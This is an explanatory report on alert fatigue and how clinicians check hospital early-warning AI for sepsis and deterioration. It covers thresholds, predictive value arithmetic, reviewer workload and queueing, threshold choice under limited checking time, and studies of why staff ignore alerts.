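# Alert fatigue and clinician checking of hospital early-warning AI

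## How early-warning alerts work and what checking one involves

A hospital early-warning system is software that repeatedly scores inpatients for the risk of sepsis or other deterioration and alerts staff when a score crosses a threshold. Sepsis is an abnormal response to infection that damages the body's own organs. Deterioration is broader, and studies usually define it as a move to intensive care, a cardiac arrest or a death on the ward. Early-warning systems, like drug-interaction pop-ups, are a kind of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians warnings or recommendations about a particular patient.

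Most alerts concern patients who would not have deteriorated, so hospitals expect a nurse or doctor to check each one before acting on it or dismissing it. Checking means comparing the alert with the chart, a reference or the patient. Staff do not always have time to check. After enough false alarms, they may also give alerts less attention or stop responding, a pattern known as alert fatigue.

Scoring patients for risk began on paper. In 1989 Liverpool Hospital in Sydney started the first medical emergency team, a group of critical-care staff who respond to patients in trouble on ordinary wards, according to *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*. Ward staff needed criteria for calling such teams, and one method was to give points for each abnormal vital sign and add them up. Britain's National Early Warning Score, now in its second version (NEWS2), still works this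 way across NHS England, though *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* notes that it leaves out age, frailty and laboratory results. Electronic records then let developers fit statistical models to dozens of measures at once. Hundreds of hospitals now use one such model, the Epic Deterioration Index, which the records company Epic builds into its software. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, compared six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays. The machine-learned eCART performed best, but the original NEWS, which a nurse can work out by hand, beat the newer Epic index.

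### From the chart to the alert

Mrs Adler, an invented patient, is 76 and on a general medical ward with heart failure. At two in the afternoon, a nurse records a breathing rate of 22 breaths a minute, oxygen saturation of 96% on room air, systolic blood pressure of 108, a pulse of 118 and a temperature of 37.9 °C. She is fully alert. The NEWS2 chart, reproduced in *The Scope of Nurses' Assessment of Deteriorating Patients in Coronary Care Units*, gives two points for her breathing rate, two for her pulse and one for her blood pressure. Her total is five, which Edelson and colleagues used as their moderate-risk threshold.

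Staff enter those numbers into the record. At the Oxford hospitals in *Effect of Digital Early Warning Scores on Hospital Vital Sign Observation Protocol*, they type them into a tablet on a wheeled stand, and the software adds up the score and displays the hospital's escalation advice. A machine-learned score uses the same entries and many more. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) describe the Epic index at Stanford Hospital, which turns 31 measures into a number between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes. The project's protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, specifies that the model uses the most recent data available, so a new score can include old measurements. For example, Mrs Adler's score at a quarter past two may combine a fresh pulse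 with a white-cell count from six that morning.

Say the score is 67. Stanford's threshold was 65, so an alert goes out. The threshold is a choice, and hospitals make it differently. Stanford picked 65 because, in its own validation, about one alert in five was right at that level and the index caught about one deterioration in five. The University of California San Diego wanted to miss less. For COMPOSER, a sepsis model that runs hourly in two emergency departments, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, fixed the threshold so as to catch 80% of cases, and earlier work put the share of correct alerts at that setting at 20.1%. (The two hospitals were predicting different things in different patients, so the figures do not rank the models.)

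At Stanford, the alert went to both the nurse and the physician, with instructions to hold a short structured huddle and work through a checklist of possible causes. No particular action was required. The two are often in different places. According to the protocol, nurses stay on one unit with a mobile computer, while physician teams, who have a dozen patients on average, spend most of the day moving between units and read the record on mobile devices.

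The San Diego alert went only to the nurse and appeared when the nurse opened the chart. The nurse could answer that no infection was suspected, that a sepsis workup was already in progress, or that a doctor would be told immediately. The first answer silenced the alert for 8 hours and the other two for 12, so a careless answer could suppress later warnings as well as dismiss the current one.

Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch program shows every emergency patient as a coloured card on a tablet. A rapid-response nurse elsewhere in the building reviews the charts of high-risk patients, then telephones the attending physician, according to Sandhu and colleagues (2020) in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Duke's clinicians had learned from an earlier alert that tired frontline staff might be the wrong people to notify, according to *Real-World Integration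 of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*.

### What the recipient sees

The simplest alerts give only a score and a statement that it is high. Most also display what this report calls cited evidence, meaning the chart data, contributing factors or source passages that support the output. For Mrs Adler, that might be her pulse, her breathing rate and the morning's white-cell count. COMPOSER displays the top reasons for the model's output. TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins, lists the measurements that went into the model with their values, and stars the most important.

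To decide which values get a star, the software replaces one value at a time with the population average and recalculates the risk. It stars the values that change the risk most (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022, *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*). A star beside Mrs Adler's pulse would show the doctor that her fast pulse had raised her score, but not why it was fast.

Many alerts also recommend an action, such as calling the doctor or starting the sepsis bundle, which is a standard set of lactate tests, blood cultures, antibiotics and intravenous fluid.

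Newer systems can also use the text of a patient's notes. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) presents COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a large language model to COMPOSER for cases where the ordinary score falls in an uncertain middle band. The software searches the notes for relevant passages and queries the language model three times about whether a given sign, such as a suspected bacterial infection, is present. Each query returns a yes or no with a short justification, and the software keeps the majority answer. A probability calculation then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure. An alert fires only if severe sepsis ranks in the top five and the notes suggest bacterial infection. San Diego ran this version silently in 2024, so no nurse saw its alerts.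 On a ward, the output for Mrs Adler could be a sentence about a possible chest infection, with a link to the progress note it was based on.

### Three depths of checking

When a nurse says she checked Mrs Adler's alert, she could mean any of three checks, which differ greatly in what they can detect.

Checking an alert may mean confirming that the data it cites are in the chart. If the alert gives a breathing rate of 22, for example, the clinician looks for that number in the recorded observations. This catches a value from the wrong day or a generated sentence about a cough that no note mentions, but it cannot catch an error in the chart itself. If a patient was taking 16 breaths a minute and someone typed 22, the alert and the chart would agree and both would be wrong. Software can screen out some bad entries. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't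 know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, which is designed to mark a case as indeterminate when its data look erroneous or unfamiliar. But 22 is an ordinary breathing rate on a hospital ward, so a filter for unusual data is unlikely to flag it.

She may have gone further and judged whether the data support the warning, which takes clinical knowledge and a wider look at the record. At ten to two, a physiotherapist had walked Mrs Adler down the corridor for the first time in a week, so her pulse of 118 is accurate but a poor sign of sepsis. In *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022), an interview study at the University of Pennsylvania, a bedside nurse complained about alerts set off by a heart rate of 120 in a patient who had just got out of bed. Clinicians in the same study wanted trends rather than single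 values, which would help with this judgement.

Circular evidence is harder to spot. An emergency physician at Duke told Sandhu and colleagues that whenever he ordered blood cultures, Sepsis Watch called within the hour. Anyone could find the order in the chart, but it recorded his own suspicion, so an alert based on it gave him no new information. Mirugwe (2026), in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, makes the same criticism of an Epic sepsis model. Citing an earlier evaluation, he reports that the model picked out high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall but in only 53% when it used only data from before a blood-culture order.

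Both of these checks rely on the record. To go beyond it, somebody has to assess the patient independently: go to the bed, count the breaths again, ask how she feels, examine her and form a view that does not start from the score. Counting exposes the mistyped breathing rate. Examination may also reveal something that was never among the model's inputs. As one emergency physician told Henry and colleagues, "[The system] can't help you with what it can't see." For example, the skin around the drip in Mrs Adler's forearm might be red and hot without anybody having written it down. She would then have an infection, even though the walk explains her pulse. A doctor who checked only the chart would have dismissed the alert for a sensible reason and been wrong.

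Bedside assessment matters just as much when no alert has fired. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* gives the example of a patient having a heart attack whose NEWS is below five but who has other signs that call for emergency care. According to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, nurses also notice changes before the vital signs shift, and then struggle to justify their concern to colleagues. Rapid-response teams allow for this by including staff worry among their calling criteria.

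Even a careful examination can't confirm an alert completely, because the alert is a forecast. Mrs Adler could look well at half past two and be ill by eight. Nurses at Duke struggled to explain this to physicians, who saw stable vital signs and no reason to treat. To address this problem, the TREWS developers delayed each alert until the record contained an indicator of organ dysfunction, giving up some warning time so that clinicians would have something to verify.

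The three depths of checking also require different people in different places. The Duke nurses worked upstairs, where they could read a chart closely but could not examine patients. They relied most on the emergency staff's notes, and when a chart contained little information, they often waited for more data before they felt confident enough to call.

### Right alerts, wrong alerts and wrong responses

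Three measures of accuracy and three kinds of response or error need exact definitions, and the data from Edelson and colleagues supply realistic numbers for the measures. Scaled down to 1,000 hospital stays, with an alert whenever NEWS reached five, their results look like this:

| | Died on the ward or moved to intensive care | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 39 | 279 | 318 |
| No alert | 7 | 675 | 682 |
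| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the problem whom the system flags, 39 of 46, or about 84%. If Mrs Adler is going to deteriorate, that is her chance of setting off an alert at some point beforehand. Specificity is the share of patients without the problem whom the system does not flag, 675 of 954, or about 71%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, 39 of 318, or about 12%. A nurse looking at an alert needs this last figure, which can be low even when sensitivity is high, because far more patients stay well than deteriorate.

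All of these figures depend on what one counts. Edelson and colleagues evaluated single readings rather than whole stays, looked only at the next 24 hours, and found that the same NEWS threshold had a sensitivity of 51.5% and a positive predictive value of 9.5%. The figures also depend on what counts as a false alarm. Two physicians reviewed 50 false alarms from COMPOSER-LLM and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert fired. A patient whom prompt treatment keeps out of intensive care can also be counted as a false alarm.

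An override is the dismissal of an alert without doing what it recommends. Mrs Adler's doctor would be right to override the alert because of the walk if she has no infection, but wrong if she has the hot forearm. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, she has no infection, but the doctor follows the alert and gives her antibiotics and a large volume of fluid, which is dangerous for someone in heart failure. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as would happen if her score stayed at 58, no alert came, and nobody looked at her arm. Ignoring an alert that did arrive is a wrong override, not an omission error.

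A clinician who does not check alerts can therefore fail in two ways. Dismissing all 318 alerts in the table unread would be correct 279 times, which is part of why the habit forms, but it would miss the 39 that mattered. Those 39 patients would be roughly where they would have been without the system, or somewhat worse off if dismissing an alert silences it for the rest of the shift. Accepting all 318 unread would catch those 39 but expose the other 279 patients to tests or treatment they did not need, which could cause harm they would otherwise have avoided.

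It is hard to tell from hospital logs whether a clinician checked an alert before responding. In San Diego, nurses responded to more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor and left only about 5.9% unanswered, but the log shows only their responses, not what they looked at first. A clinician who examined a patient carefully and didn't suspect sepsis would press the "no suspected sepsis" button, but one of the Pennsylvania clinicians admitted to pressing it many times "just to get it off the screen".

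One remedy may not fix both failures. Fewer false alarms give staff less reason to dismiss alerts unread, but a system that is usually right may also encourage automation bias, in which people rely on its output instead of finding and weighing information themselves. A clinician who used TREWS and generally favored such tools worried about colleagues who let a tool tell them what to do "and stop assessing".

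## How many alerts arrive and how long checking takes

Whether a nurse checks Mrs Adler's alert properly depends partly on how many other alerts are waiting and how many of the last few were wrong. The model's sensitivity, its specificity, and the prevalence of the condition (the share of patients who have it) determine how often alerts are wrong.

### Why most sepsis alerts are false

If 70 of 1,000 admitted patients develop sepsis, a model with a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% flags about 23 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 930, or about 158 people. Staff therefore receive alerts about 181 patients, 23 of whom develop sepsis. The positive predictive value is 12.7%, so staff check roughly eight patients for each true case.

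The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The first product gives the true alerts as a share of all admissions, and the last gives the false alerts. A specificity of 83% still produces many false alerts because the remaining 17% applies to patients without sepsis, who outnumber those with sepsis thirteen to one.

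The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before any alert, the odds of sepsis are 70 to 930, or about 1 to 13. An alert multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.33 ÷ 0.17, which is a little under 2. This raises the patient's chance of sepsis from 1 in 14 to about 1 in 8, so a doctor learns only a little from the alert.

These inputs come from a real evaluation. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the first Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals were using, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, Wong and colleagues counted 6,971 flagged stays and 1,709 missed cases. That leaves 843 true alerts, which works out at a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity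 of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. (The last figure is slightly lower than in the example because the actual prevalence was 6.6%.)

Of those 843 patients, 183 did not receive antibiotics on time, so the model flagged about 38 stays for each patient whose treatment was late.

Epic objected that the Michigan team had used a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would have missed more. The two sides also defined sepsis differently, with Epic using billing codes. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepted Epic's analysis under that definition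 but thought billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

A more sensitive model can also have a low positive predictive value. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* (2022) describes a model that detected 388 of 557 sepsis cases (70% sensitivity) with 81% specificity. Its positive predictive value was 11%, because only 3.2% of the patients had sepsis.

### The newer Epic model

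Epic released a rebuilt model in 2022, so the Michigan figures are partly out of date. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) give those counts in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the largest test of the new version so far. They followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

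| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours | Alerts per case within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 13% | 35 | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 26% | 26 | 60 |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 37 | 25% | 22 | 24 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 35 | 20% | 21 | 43 |

At the same sensitivity, the old model's positive predictive value at these systems was between 7% and 14%, so staff using the new one check roughly half as many patients to find a case. The alert thresholds vary widely. Michigan's was a score of 14, and it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would have sent out many more alerts at Michigan's threshold.

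Two features of the study may make the model look better than it is. First, on Epic's advice, the team left out patients who became septic within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Second, the hospitals were using the model live, and a patient counted as septic only if somebody ordered cultures and gave antibiotics, both of which an alert can prompt. The team found that the sepsis rate stayed level after the new model arrived, which is some reassurance on the second point.

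*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, avoided the second problem by studying scores that no clinician saw. The study covered 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston and used the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. Counted by stay, 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis, or six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers assessed the model hour by hour through each stay, the figure was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They used the general version of the model, and tuning it to the hospitals' own patients would probably have improved both figures.

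To see why the two counts differ so much, suppose Mrs Adler's score crosses the threshold on Monday afternoon, Tuesday night and Wednesday morning, and she becomes septic on Thursday afternoon. Counting by stay, as in the fourth column of the table, gives one true positive, while counting by alert with a 12-hour limit gives three false positives. The count by stay suits a hospital that puts flagged patients on a watch list. The count by alert is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to decide at each alert whether something is wrong now.

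The older model shows the same gap in emergency care. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (2024), Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues examined its alerts at two Houston hospitals. Of 7,183 visits with an alert, 2,253 (31%) involved sepsis. The positive predictive value was 7.6% within a six-hour window, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

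Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, as San Diego does for 8 or 12 hours. This reduces interruptions but, as Wong and colleagues point out in their four-system study, does not make the remaining alerts more accurate. It can also hide alerts that matter. Tuttle and colleagues measured this effect with the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who will become septic above one who will not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. When they muted alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that patients who become septic often trigger an early false alarm that mutes a later, correct alert.

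### How many arrive in a day

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted daily alerts from the first Epic sepsis model, allowing at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before their first Covid case, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 inpatients on an average day, and 953 of them, or 9%, set off an alert. Three weeks after it, the hospitals had 6,634 inpatients, and 1,363 of them, or 21%, set off an alert. Two weeks later the share was 23%.

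Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The wards had 35% fewer patients but 43% more alerts. Averaged across the hospitals, alerts rose from about 40 to 57 per hospital per day, though the hospitals differed widely in size. These figures count at most one alert per patient, so the number of messages on screens may have been higher.

At the University of Michigan, nurses reported that the system was alerting too much. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid admission. One possible reason for the number of alerts is that the model had become less accurate, since it was not built for patients with Covid. However, the researchers did not measure accuracy, and they note that correct alerts can also be disruptive when staff are short. More than a quarter of patients admitted in the first wave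 went to intensive care or died, so even a perfectly accurate model would have produced many alerts.

Alerts can also bunch at particular times. The University Hospital of Bern, in Switzerland, piloted BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care, with 212 patients over 114 days. Clinicians noticed frequent alarms just after patients arrived. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) had logged every run of the model, so they could check this. *A global log for medical AI* reports that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. In that hour, patients who later went into organ failure set off 16.4 alarms per 100 patient-hours and patients who stayed stable set off 17.4, so the alarms did not help identify who would deteriorate. Doctors were already paying close attention to new arrivals, and the hospital stopped sending physicians alerts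 from the first hour.

The Bern records also suggest that an alarm can create work beyond reading a chart. In the four hours after a circulatory alarm, 74% of patients had a lactate test, compared with 60% at randomly chosen times. Doctors may have ordered the extra tests to check the alarm, or because they had noticed the decline that triggered it. Testing may in turn affect the number of alarms, and a patient may have none because they had no recent blood test. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, BEACON's average risk estimate was 0.18 when the last laboratory result was under 2 hours old and 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old.

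The pilot produced 223,840 records, nearly 2,000 a day, but each record is a run of the model, not an alarm. Epic's sepsis model recalculates every 15 minutes, so it would produce 48,000 scores a day in a hospital with 500 patients. Anyone who asks clinicians to check every output therefore has to specify whether a score that triggers no alert counts as an output.

### Comparing the work with the time available

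Reviewer utilisation is the checking work that arrives in an hour divided by the staff time available for it in that hour:

Utilisation = (alerts per hour × hours per check) ÷ (reviewers × share of their time free)

A hospital with 500 inpatients and the 21% daily alert rate from the pandemic count would get 105 alerts a day, or about 4.4 an hour. If each check takes 10 minutes, that is about 44 minutes of checking an hour. One rapid-response nurse doing all the checks with a quarter of her time free would have only 15 minutes an hour for them, a utilisation of 2.9.

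Above 1, a backlog grows for as long as the conditions last. This nurse can finish one and a half checks an hour while 4.4 arrive, so she falls behind by nearly three an hour. After an eight-hour shift, 23 alerts are waiting. Changing the inputs gives these results:

| Change to the example | Utilisation |
|---|---|
| None | 2.9 |
| 9% of patients alert each day, as before the pandemic | 1.25 |
| A check takes 5 minutes | 1.5 |
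| A check takes 20 minutes | 5.8 |
| Two reviewers, each with a quarter of their time free | 1.5 |
| One reviewer with all of her time free | 0.73 |
| 9% of patients alert and a check takes 5 minutes | 0.63 |

The ten minutes is an assumption, and it is the least certain input because a check can mean such different things. Confirming that Mrs Adler's pulse of 118 is in the chart might take a minute. Reading enough of her notes to find out about her walk with the physiotherapist would take longer, and going to her bedside from another floor could easily take twenty minutes. With the other inputs unchanged, the nurse keeps up only if the average check takes less than about three and a half minutes. She could probably manage that if she only confirmed the numbers.

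The result also depends heavily on who does the checking. Suppose the same 105 alerts go to bedside nurses who each look after five patients. There are then 100 nursing posts, each getting about one alert a day, or ten minutes' work in 24 hours. By this arithmetic, the nurses have plenty of time. Time runs short where the checks fall to a few people, such as a night doctor covering several wards or the rapid-response nurses at Duke.

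Yet the complaints at Michigan came from nurses, at a time when an average of about one in five patients across the 24 hospitals triggered an alert each day. The minutes spent on each alert can't be the whole burden. Interruptions and repeated false alarms also affect how people respond, and a daily average is a poor guide to the worst hour of a shift.

### Why delays start before the backlog does

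At a utilisation of 0.9, alerts would already be waiting a long time, even though the reviewer has a tenth of her time to spare.

Backlogs form because alerts arrive unevenly and a reviewer can't save the free time from a quiet half-hour for a busy one. If three extra alerts arrive together, she has another half-hour of work to clear in her spare time. At a utilisation of 0.5, she has 30 spare minutes an hour and catches up in one hour. At 0.9, she has six, so catching up takes five hours, and another cluster may well arrive before she finishes.

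Queueing theory gives an exact result for a simple case. Assume that one full-time reviewer takes alerts in order, that they arrive at random, and that the length of a check varies randomly around its average (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution). The average wait before a check begins is then:

Average wait = average check time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With ten-minute checks, the wait is 10 minutes at a utilisation of 0.5, 40 minutes at 0.8, 90 minutes at 0.9 and over three hours at 0.95. It rises steeply because the formula divides by 1 minus utilisation, which shrinks towards zero as utilisation approaches 1. If a reviewer can spend only a quarter of each hour on alerts, a ten-minute check takes about 40 minutes to complete, and the waits at each utilisation are roughly four times as long.

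How much a delay in checking matters depends on how early the alert comes. At Emory, the new Epic model's correct alerts came a median of 1.9 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so a 90-minute wait before anyone opened the chart would use up most of that time. At Oregon, the median was 10.3 hours, and the same wait would use up a much smaller share.

Real queues also have busy periods. In the four-system study, alerts were most frequent immediately after admission. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours of a stay crossed the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later on. If a hospital admits many patients in the late afternoon, its utilisation could average 0.6 over the day and still be well above 1 at five o'clock. A reviewer can shorten the wait for patients with the highest scores by checking them first, but patients with lower scores then wait even longer.

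### Choosing a threshold when checks are limited

If staff can't check everyone, the hospital has to decide how many patients to flag. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of that decision in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* and tested it on records from the NewYork-Presbyterian hospital system.

In their model, a reviewer looks after a fixed number of patients and can check only some of them during a shift. Each patient has a baseline chance of coming to the reviewer's attention without an alert, for example because a colleague calls. An alert raises that chance by a fixed amount but does not guarantee a check. Imperfect compliance here means that reviewers skip some flagged patients and check some unflagged ones. When more patients come to the reviewer's attention than the reviewer can check, the reviewer sees a random subset of them, much as if they took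 calls in the order they came. The aim is to check as many of the patients who need it as possible.

The model's example has 100 people and 20 places. An unflagged person has a 10% chance of asking for a place, and a flagged person has a 60% chance. Risk is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the algorithm ranks everyone perfectly. If the hospital flags the top 10%, it can expect 15 requests, which leaves five places unused. Flagging the top 20% raises the expected number to 20, so that seems the natural cutoff.

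Flagging the top 30% is slightly better, even though it produces 25 requests for the 20 places. The newly flagged people are at fairly high risk, and they take places that would otherwise have gone to unflagged people at much lower risk. At 40%, the next group flagged is at lower risk and starts to pull the average down. The expected number of people in need who are served is 9.75, 14.0, 14.2 and 14.0 for the four thresholds. In this example, leaving places empty means that far fewer people in need are served, while flagging more people than it takes to fill the places adds very little.

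Chan and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in a large-scale approximation of their model. One threshold just fills the available places, and another maximizes the average risk of the patients served. The best choice is whichever of the two flags more patients.

The researchers used 85,160 patient encounters at eight hospitals for the hospital test. A clinical colleague supplied the other inputs: a physician assistant covers 200 patients a shift and checks 10% of those without an alert and 60% of those with one. The researchers varied the number of checks the assistant could do in eight hours from 10 to 100, which allows from 48 minutes down to just under 5 minutes per check. Like the ten minutes above, these figures are assumptions, so the test cannot show how long a check takes. The researchers then drew 8,000 groups of 200 patients from the records and counted how many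 sepsis cases each policy found.

With these inputs, the threshold that gives the highest-risk average for the Epic model flags the top 8%, or 16 patients. Including the patients who come up anyway, there are about 28 checks. If the assistant has time for fewer than 28, the hospital should still flag 16. If she has time for 40, it should flag 40, and if she has time for 60, it should flag 80. A reviewer who needs ten minutes for each check and has a quarter of her shift free could do only 12, so the hospital should flag 16.

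Hospitals often choose a threshold for its accuracy alone, as San Diego did when it aimed to catch 80% of cases. In the simulation, always flagging the top 20% or the top 40% found up to 40% fewer cases than the best threshold for the same number of checks. Making up a 40% loss would take about two-thirds more staff time. A single fixed threshold is therefore unlikely to suit both a well-staffed weekday and a short-staffed night shift. A hospital could respond by moving the threshold or adding dedicated reviewers.

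Limited checking time also affected which model was better. The second Epic model scored higher on the usual measure, AUC (0.826), than a model the team had trained on the hospital records using a common method called XGBoost (0.806). But when the assistant could do only 10 to 30 checks, the XGBoost model found 13.1% more sepsis cases on average, and at best 22.8% more. AUC gives equal weight to every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half the patients in the hospital, while XGBoost did better over the narrower range that a busy reviewer would use. Chan and colleagues propose a replacement, Operational AUC, which counts only the thresholds a hospital would choose given its staff, and which correctly ranked XGBoost higher, at 0.39 to 0.34. They do not recommend their XGBoost model for clinical use, and because they trained it on local records, it may have had an advantage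 that it would lose at other hospitals.

The model's assumption that the assistant allocates checks at random matters fairly little. When Chan and colleagues let her favour patients with higher scores, their recommended threshold stayed close to the best one except when she could do very few checks, and the fixed thresholds still lost up to 50%. The baseline assumption is more doubtful, because the main model treats unflagged patients who come to the assistant's attention as no sicker than average, whereas a nurse who telephones about a patient usually has a reason. In an extension of the model, Chan and colleagues find that if those patients are at higher risk, the hospital should flag fewer people.

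The model also counts a check as a success if it happens at any point in the eight-hour shift, so a septic patient checked in the seventh hour counts the same as one checked in the first. A threshold that fills every checking slot leaves the assistant no free time. Utilisation is then exactly 1, where the queueing formula gives unbounded waits, and only the end of the shift keeps them finite. A hospital that cared about the delay would leave some of the assistant's time free by flagging fewer patients than the model's threshold does.

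A larger gap is that the model treats checking time as the only downside of a false alert. It leaves out the harm of unnecessary treatment, and it assumes the assistant has a 60% chance of checking a flagged patient whether the hospital flags 16 patients or 80. If she responds to a smaller share of alerts as the number rises, the advice to flag 80 patients when there is time for 60 checks could lead her to check fewer of the patients who need her.

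## Why clinicians ignore alerts

Studies of drug alerts and bedside alarms suggest that staff may well respond to a smaller share of alerts as the number rises, but researchers disagree about why. The right fix depends on the reason. Extra staff won't help much if nurses ignore an alert because it is usually wrong, and a brighter pop-up won't help if they have no time to read it.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

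The simplest explanation is overload. Clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, and even dismissing an alert unread takes some effort. If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they have more work, when their patients are more complicated, and when more of the alerts contain nothing new. By this explanation, a nurse who ignored Mrs Adler's alert at the end of a bad shift would have read it on a quiet morning.

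Desensitisation means that people stop noticing what they see over and over. Clinicians pay the most attention to an alert when it is new and less as they see it more, even if it is accurate and the ward is calm. Responses should therefore peak soon after a hospital introduces an alert and then decline. Retiring old alerts or changing their appearance should restore some attention.

Clinicians may also learn from experience how often to respond to alerts. In laboratory experiments, people come to act on a warning about as often as it has proved right, which psychologists call probability matching. In the earlier NEWS example, 39 of 318 alerts were correct, or about 12%. Staff who matched that rate would respond to about 39 alerts. If they chose those alerts at random, they would reach only about five of the 39 patients who deteriorated, though a nurse who knows her patients would do better.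 On this account, response rates stay low on quiet days and after a redesign, and rise only when the alerts become more accurate.

All three could operate on the same ward.

### A test in New York clinics

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested the overload and desensitisation explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They used the records of 93 family doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as a flu vaccine or a diabetes test, and 326,203 drug alerts, which warned of interactions and allergies. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

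The researchers had no validated way to measure overload from records, so they devised their own. They measured the amount of work by each clinician's patients and visits per year, and its complexity by alerts per visit and illnesses per patient. They could not read more than a million alerts to see which were useful, so they treated repetition as a sign that an alert was not. An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of reminders and nearly a third of drug alerts were repeats.

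They then compared clinicians with one another. The table below splits the clinicians at the median for each measure. The middle columns show the share of reminders each half accepted, and the last column shows the effect after adjusting for the other measures.

| Measure | Acceptance, lower half | Acceptance, upper half | Adjusted effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% | 30% lower for each extra reminder |
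| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% | 10% lower for each extra 5 percentage points |
| Illnesses per patient | 23.5% | 18.9% | Lower, but possibly by chance |
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% | No clear effect |
| Patients per year | 21.7% | 20.7% | Left out, as it overlaps with visits |
| Drug alerts per visit | 19.8% | 22.7% | 91% higher for each extra drug alert |

The 30% is a relative fall. If a clinician accepts 20 of every 100 reminders, the expected number would be about 14 with one more reminder per visit and about 10 with two more.

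Several predictions failed. Clinicians with more visits were no less likely to accept reminders, which counts against a simple link between workload and fatigue. Those who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, although overload would be expected to reduce acceptance. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor explains this, such as having patients who take many drugs. Repetition and complexity were associated with lower acceptance of drug alerts, as expected, but neither effect was statistically clear after adjustment. Acceptance was already so close to zero that it could hardly fall. Even nurse practitioners, who were over four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, accepted only 0.9% of them.

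The researchers found less support for desensitisation. They tracked responses to six newly introduced reminders month by month, looking for an early peak followed by a decline. Only a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65 showed this pattern, and the researchers think the season explains the drop, because patients who come in late in the winter have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Responses to two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

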